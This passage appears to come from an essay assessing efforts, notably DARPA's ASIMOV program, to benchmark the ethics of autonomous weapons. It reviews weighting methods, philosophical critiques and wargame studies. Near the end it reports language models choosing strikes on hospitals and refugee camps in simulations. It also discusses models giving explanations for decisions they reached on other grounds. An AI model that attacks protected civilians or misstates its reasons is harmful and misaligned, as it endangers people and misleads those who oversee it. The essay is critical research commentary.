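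The equal weights in the second row are even less informative, because with only two attributes, that formula gives both the same weight whatever the data.

The third method uses a prior, which is an expert's prediction made before the simulation. The expert predicted a 70 to 30 split for force protection, close to the simulated 74 to 26. For proportionality, the expert predicted 10 to 90, and the simulation gave 20 to 80. The method gives more weight where the prediction was less accurate, so proportionality received 93 percent of the weight, though the expert never had to say it was more important. If the prediction for proportionality had been exactly right, it would have had no weight, and scenario 1 would have won by 15 to 8.

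Akay and colleagues take the result as a sign that the process should include human judgment. That may well be true, but this method uses the expert's judgment strangely. Their partial defence is that the decision-maker has already approved the measurements and built each value's importance into its scale. But the calculated weights then change that balance for reasons unrelated to importance.

They also claim that if casualties are high in every scenario, and therefore vary little, casualties should get less weight. This is reasonable if the only aim is to choose between the scenarios, because casualties would barely distinguish them. But a score for ethical readiness also has to help a commander decide whether to use the weapon at all. If every option would kill a hundred civilians, those deaths are the most important fact about the options, and giving them less weight could make the least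 bad one look acceptable. The entropy formula also doesn't implement the claim, because it depends only on how the variance is split, not on its size. Casualties that varied by the same small amount everywhere would get the largest possible weight.

Another problem with adding weighted values together is that a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. With weights of 0.54 and 0.46, one extra point of force protection makes up for almost 1.2 lost points of proportionality, and enough military advantage can make up for any ethical rating. Diller and colleagues avoid this trade in REBAR by taking the lowest passing score instead of a weighted sum.

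The example provides no real evidence about weapons because its 1,200 data points are synthetic, drawn from a probability distribution that stands in for a simulator. Akay and colleagues also assume that someone has already found valid ways to measure the ethical attributes. They admit that some principles may have no satisfactory measure, and would leave those to the commander. They list measuring proportionality as future work, so the attribute that received 93 percent of the weight doesn't have a working measure yet.

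They suggest that a weapon could use the same method on board, running simulations to derive its own weights before deciding whether to fire. It could do this without any expert's prior. The weights would then depend on which situations the designers chose to simulate, so the designers could end up setting the weapon's values without ever stating them.

### Learning a stakeholder's preferences

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, March 2026), written by researchers at MIT and Saab, starts from a stakeholder's preferences instead. Its method searches for useful test cases while learning what a particular stakeholder cares about. The paper's acknowledgement of DARPA funding doesn't mention ASIMOV. Saab and MIT do have an ASIMOV contract to develop RESPECT (Responsible Ethical Standards for Pioneering Effective Combat Technologies), a framework meant to vary scenarios step by step and show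 how a system's ethical behaviour responds. Two of RESPECT's leaders, Devesh Upadhyay and Chuchu Fan, also co-wrote *SEED-SET*.

The method uses two statistical models, each of which also estimates its own uncertainty. The first predicts measurable outcomes, such as cost or damage, from the details of a scenario. The second predicts how much a stakeholder will like those outcomes. Nobody has a correct number for that, so the second model is trained on many judgements about which of two scenarios has the preferable outcomes. A search rule then picks the next pair of scenarios to test, favouring those that would reduce the uncertainty in either model and those whose outcomes the stakeholder is likely to prefer.

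This reduces the amount of testing needed, which matters when simulations and experts' time are expensive. It also requires strong assumptions. The stakeholder must answer honestly and keep the same preferences throughout, and the testers must know every relevant outcome in advance. If nobody thought to measure damage to a hospital's power supply, the score would omit it, however many questions the stakeholder answered.

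Parashar and colleagues tried the method on civilian problems. One was where to place small energy sources on a power grid, where the outcomes were cost, resilience, evenness of voltage, and service to rural or underserved areas. Another was a drone that searches for fires and decides whether to spray a chemical retardant or keep looking. In both, the language model GPT-4o stood in for the human stakeholder and chose according to written instructions.

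The method did better than the alternatives in both experiments. Parashar and colleagues report up to twice as many preferred test cases and 1.25 times the coverage of possible scenarios. The advantage was largest on complicated problems. A simpler model that didn't predict outcomes still beat random search on a small grid, but it didn't work on a larger one.

"Preferred" means different things in the two experiments, though. For the grid, GPT-4o preferred designs that served underserved areas, and used cost to decide close cases. For the fires, it was told to prefer the more difficult scenario, with more chemical damage and a higher risk of the fire spreading. A high score in the fire experiment means the method found a hard test, not that the drone behaved well.

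To measure success, Parashar and colleagues wrote a formula by hand to match each set of instructions. The grid formula subtracts half the cost from the score for underserved areas. The fire formula adds chemical damage to the risk of spread and ignores the damage from fires the drone leaves burning. The experiments therefore show that the method can follow a given criterion, but not that the criterion is right, which Parashar and colleagues explicitly decline to comment on.

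GPT-4o was also an easy stakeholder to learn from because it mostly compared a few numbers by a stated rule. That may be why the results hardly changed when the team used vaguer instructions or two other OpenAI models. A person who had to weigh soldiers' lives against patients' lives might hesitate or give a different answer the next day. The team ran one test with data on how real people chose to travel between Sydney and Melbourne, but a language model still made the comparisons. The scenarios it picked as likely to favour air travel had an average waiting time of 87 minutes, against 47 in the real data. The team attributes this to its simulator, which produced long waits too often.

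In the results most relevant to ASIMOV, the optimal grid design changed with the stakeholder. For a stakeholder who cared mainly about underserved areas, the optimal design served those areas well at a high cost. For one who cared mainly about low cost, it was cheap but served underserved areas poorly.

In a further test, GPT-4o looked for a fair compromise between policymakers, utility operators, a community advocate and market operators. Removing a single entry from one panel member's list changed what counted as fair. When the utility operators' and market operators' lists both included cost, the search settled on cheap designs that did little for underserved areas. When the team removed cost from only the utility operators' list, the designs became more expensive and served those areas better.

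A version for weapons could show where people's values differ. For the convoy, testers could learn separate preferences for the commander, a military lawyer and people who live near the hospital, and publish a result for each. But somebody would have to choose the panel, decide which outcomes its members could ask about, and decide what result is good enough. Richard and colleagues leave that last decision to the authority that puts a system into service. For an American weapon that authority is the military, so even perfectly measured preferences from the residents might have no effect on whether the drone is used.

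## Can a benchmark measure ethics at all?

Even if everyone agreed on whose values to use, testers would still have to measure them, and DARPA makes two claims about that. By limiting the benchmark to standards that people can list, DARPA makes the narrow claim that testers can score how well a weapon complies with stated rules. But in the solicitation, DARPA also promises to measure the "ethical ability" of autonomous systems and the "ethicality" of their decisions, which is a much broader claim about scoring ethics itself. Critics of ethics benchmarks mostly dispute the broad claim, though some of their objections also apply to the narrow one.

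### Who has the answer key?

A benchmark is a set of test cases plus a way of scoring the answers, so testers need to know which answers are right. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that ethics has no agreed right answers and that a benchmark for it is impossible.

They start with moral dilemmas, which AI researchers often use as test questions. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a variant, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. A theory that counts only deaths recommends acting in both cases, but one that forbids using a person as a means to an end rules out the push. Philosophers use such cases to expose this kind of disagreement, so a tester who marks one answer as correct misunderstands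 their purpose.

Opinion surveys don't supply the missing answers either. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online game, people chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Matching the most popular choices wouldn't show that a car acts ethically, because the players could all be wrong.

LaCroix and Luccioni also point out that scoring moral correctness presupposes moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks. Some philosophers believe that such claims only express attitudes, and others that they are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni object that people who build benchmarks assume realism without defending it, though they don't try to settle the question themselves. Their complaint is fair, but it shows only that nobody has justified the benchmarks, not that they are impossible.

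They consider the reply that a vision system can learn to tell unicorns from horses although unicorns don't exist. They answer that people agree on what a unicorn looks like and can check the system against real pictures. They accept that testers could measure social conventions in a similar way, as long as the testers don't call the result ethics.

This concession provides most of the support for DARPA's narrow claim. Arkin and colleagues count 196 states as parties to the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The rules consist of prohibitions, permissions and obligations, which logicians can write in deontic logic, a formal language for duties. Testers can therefore mark a deliberate attack on a refugee camp as a violation without deciding whether moral facts exist. Similarly, *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes two ethics tests built from medical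 cases for which practitioners already have clear guidelines.

The broad claim is harder to defend. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that moral reasoning can lead to the conclusion that all warfare is unethical, and every weapon would fail a benchmark based on that conclusion. *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) proposes that researchers write down what each moral theory requires, with expert help, and score systems against a named theory. That would make clear what the scores mean, but they would still measure compliance with a stated standard.

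The word "ethical" can hide the difference between ethics and legal compliance. West Point is trying out software that gives cadets an "ethical score" for their decisions about using autonomous weapons. Bartelt (2026) explains in *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the score is the software's confidence that an action complies with the law of armed conflict.

Some researchers try to avoid needing correct verdicts by scoring the reasoning instead. For the MoReBench test, philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should include, and leading language models did poorly. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the checklists were partly to blame. They found that 44 percent of the checklists broke MoReBench's own rule about how general the items should be. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by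 18.4 points on average, though the models' answers hadn't changed.

Zhu and Lazar also asked the models to write checklists themselves. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the three leading models' lists captured 84 to 89 percent of what the philosophers had included. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that the models reason better than MoReBench suggested. But a much smaller model, Mistral 7B, captured 86 percent, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so listing the relevant considerations seems to be the easy part of moral reasoning. A drone could list a hospital as a consideration and still give it too little weight.

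LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that any test will miss most rare situations, because the world can produce endlessly many. This would apply even if moral facts existed. It affects the narrow claim too, since a weapon could obey the law in every test and break it in a case nobody imagined. But if this argument showed that benchmarks are impossible, it would also rule out crash tests, which leave out most kinds of crash and are still useful to people buying cars.

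### Weighing civilians against military advantage

Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common scale can measure both. One test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose a commander can't decide whether to destroy a convoy at the risk of three patients' lives or to let it go. If the options were exactly equal, any small improvement to one should settle the matter. Yet learning that the strike would also spare a parked taxi probably wouldn't help the commander decide. This suggests that the options weren't equal to begin with, and that no single number could represent each one. A sceptic can reply that the commander just doesn't know the exact values, but in that case the testers don't know them either.

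The law requires this sort of comparison. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* quotes, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" relative to the military advantage, but it doesn't specify how many civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying a bridge, for example. The objection applies to DARPA's narrow claim because this proportionality rule is one of the stated rules.

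American commanders have used casualty thresholds to determine who must approve a strike, but a person still had to decide whether the harm was excessive. The same work describes thresholds that a legal scholar pieced together from leaked documents and testimony. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the reported threshold for urban strikes was 35.

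The best reply to the objection is that many comparisons don't need a common scale. If two attacks achieve the same military result, the one that endangers fewer civilians is better in that respect, however much weight anyone gives to civilian lives. Some extreme cases are also clear, such as flattening an occupied hospital to kill one sentry. A benchmark could score these cases and leave the contested ones to people.

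When a team combines everything into one number, the choice of weights can decide the result, as it did in the UNSW example. Arkin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by scoring law and ethics separately, but their legal score still depends on a military lawyer's judgment. In hard cases, it would measure how far the weapon agrees with that lawyer. It would be sensible to have several lawyers judge the same cases independently. If they often disagreed about which attacks were excessive, small differences between weapons' scores would mean very little.

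### Can a test reveal the right reasons?

Peter Asaro, a professor of media at the New School and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative". In his view, people develop moral character over a lifetime, partly by making poor decisions and learning from them, which is unlike practising chess billions of times. That may be how people become good, but it doesn't rule out assessing the result. Armies routinely assess officers' judgment without knowing how they acquired it.

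The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two arguments against autonomous weapons in 2015. The first is that a machine can't replicate human moral judgment, because no list of rules can capture it. The second is that even a machine whose decisions matched a good person's would be morally deficient in one respect, because it couldn't act for the right reasons. A benchmark that records only behaviour would give the person and the machine the same score.

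AI researchers have a practical version of this worry. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes how Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, or producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, or producing them for appropriate reasons. A system could imitate moral reasoning from its training data, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further obstacles that Haas and colleagues see to testing language models. Moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, and a model may answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints instead of a stable one.

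Some evidence suggests that good scores can mislead. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) used 500 moral questions and found that models could agree closely with most people's verdicts while giving systematically different reasons for them. For instance, a model might call an act disrespectful where people saw a breach of trust.

The difference between moral performance and moral competence matters for weapons because it affects what they do in unfamiliar situations. For example, a drone might spare hospitals only because every hospital in its training scenes had a red cross on the roof. It would pass a test with similar scenes but attack a hospital without the cross. Haas and colleagues, in a passage quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, think that proof of competence is probably the best evidence of reliable moral performance at scale.

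Test ports partly address this. Arkin and colleagues plan to use them to read records of how the weapon senses targets and reasons about context and engagement. In a simple drone program, the recorded values may be the ones that control the decision, so reading them would show how the drone reached it.

A language model's written explanation is weaker evidence, because the model may have decided on some other basis. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) warns that good moral reasoning can be hard to distinguish from rhetoric that merely justifies a decision. It proposes challenging each step of the argument, on the theory that an imitation should fail under questioning. This may expose a crude imitation, but a model could also be good at defending reasons it never used.

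Testers can learn more by changing one detail of the scene at a time. They could remove the patients from the hospital, then put them back and repaint the trucks. The presence of patients should affect the drone's decision, but the colour of the trucks should not. Testers could also withhold information the drone needs. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists recognising missing information among five parts of moral competence. It criticises existing tests for pointing out the morally important features in advance, since a weapon has to find those features itself and sometimes recognise that it can't.

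Peggy Wu, a research scientist at RTX, told The New Republic that for people, doubt is more like probability, and that the calculations quickly become enormous. Probability can represent doubt about whether a building is occupied, but it is less clear how it would represent doubt about whether destroying the convoy is worth the lives of the people inside.

Test ports and altered scenes can therefore show which facts a decision depends on, but not whether the machine cares about them or understands what killing means. Knowing which facts matter to the decision may be enough to predict the machine's behaviour. Even a perfect test wouldn't satisfy someone who believes that only a person should decide to kill, but that objection is more to the weapon than to the measurement.

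Even the narrow claim needs careful wording. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* quotes the law professor Marco Sassoli, who points out that humanitarian law is addressed only to human beings. A drone can't obey or break that law, so strictly speaking, testers can only score whether the drone's choice would be lawful for the people who use it.

### What happens when the score matters

If a benchmark score affects which weapons the military buys, makers have a reason to design weapons that score well. LaCroix and Luccioni warn that if a poor benchmark becomes the target, companies will advertise systems as ethical even though nobody has measured their ethics. In their example, buyers may prefer a driverless car that always protects its passengers, even if the ethical choice would sometimes be to swerve and sacrifice them. A military customer may likewise prefer a weapon that rarely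 abandons an attack, and a lenient benchmark would help the maker sell it.

The objection applies fully to the narrow claim. A developer could tune a drone to familiar legal scenarios without making it safer in other situations. A commander could then treat a high score as permission to use the drone. Jeremy Davis, a philosopher at the University of Georgia who applied for ASIMOV funding, told The New Republic about a fear that soldiers would excuse a killing by saying the computer told them to do it. People under time pressure already tend to rely too much on automated advice, and an official ethical score could make them less likely to question it.

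Weapons makers also help write these tests. When The New Republic asked Asaro whether it was worrying that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he replied, "I mean, they do anyway." That is a realistic view of the industry, but it is a poor reason to let contractors write the official test as well.

DARPA has a partial defence, because not all of the contractors make weapons and its plan allows the government team that checks the benchmarks to supply its own scenarios and algorithms. If that team kept some scenarios secret, contractors would find it harder to prepare their weapons for the test. If the tools are released publicly, outsiders could also look for lenient thresholds. No public evidence shows that a contractor has weakened a test, but the teams have published too little for outsiders to rule it out.

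A low score can also be a reason not to use a weapon, as Kitware's team concluded about its drone near bystanders. But nothing in ASIMOV requires a commander to act on a low score.

### The case for trying

Arkin and colleagues believe war is unusually suited to this kind of measurement. States have been writing down its rules since the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and most have accepted them. Few other areas of ethics have written standards with such broad support. Arkin and colleagues argue that if engineers can encode these standards, commanders could have justified confidence in a weapon before using it, and civilians might suffer less.

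Human soldiers also set a low standard in some respects. Many of the people The New Republic interviewed pointed out that humans often behave terribly. One applicant for ASIMOV funding saw no reason in theory why an AI couldn't follow the law of armed conflict far more strictly than people do. A machine doesn't panic or take revenge, which are advantages if it can also recognise a civilian and judge what counts as excessive harm.

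Whether autonomous weapons would reduce civilian harm is an empirical question, and Arkin and colleagues present no comparison with human soldiers. A benchmark could help answer it by putting trained people and machines through the same scenarios. Even a favourable result would be incomplete, because a weapon that causes less harm per attack could cause more in total if commanders used it more often. Still, both people who hope machines will protect civilians better and people who doubt it need some way to measure that protection.

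Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond and a visiting scholar at DARPA, defends the program without assuming it will work. Crootof told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. That fits the doubts Klausutis expressed in DARPA's announcement. Crootof's argument is probably the best one for ASIMOV, since a well-documented failure could discourage armies from trusting such scores.

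That depends on recognising a failure, and a benchmark that gives bad ethical verdicts could still meet DARPA's program metrics. To learn what Crootof wants to know, the teams would have to say in advance what would count against their method and then publish the result. For example, they could test whether independent lawyers and ethicists, judging the same runs without seeing the scores, rank the weapons in the same order as the benchmark.

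### Counting violations instead

In the October 2025 paper *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute took a more modest approach. Drinkall counted how often language models chose to attack protected targets and explicitly did not claim to know the correct decision in each crisis.

Each simulation had six fictional nations, all run by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every nation chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Five were strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The other 15 included diplomacy and cyber operations. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

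| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The percentages are shares of simulations, not of decisions. With six nations, 14 turns and three actions each, a simulation could contain 252 actions, so Llama's average of 3.47 civilian strikes would be about 1.4 percent of them. Even that rate is alarming when the targets include refugee camps. The only statistically significant difference in average civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes.

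Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital, based on three historical attacks on each kind of target. The strikes that the models chose averaged 16.5 expected deaths in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have missed much of the danger. The death estimates are rough, and Drinkall recommends using them only to compare models.

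This method avoids much of the dispute about correct answers, because hardly anyone defends attacking a refugee camp. It also avoids the hardest legal work. The list of actions already labels each target as civilian, dual-use or military, whereas a real weapon would have to identify the type of target from its sensors. Dual-use strikes may be lawful, and Drinkall counts them without judging whether they were proportionate.

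The set-up probably affected the numbers as well. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates are poor evidence about current systems, although researchers could repeat the test on them. WARBENCH is a similar, more recent benchmark. Any count of violations needs to be paired with a measure of military success, because a model that never attacked anything would have no violations.
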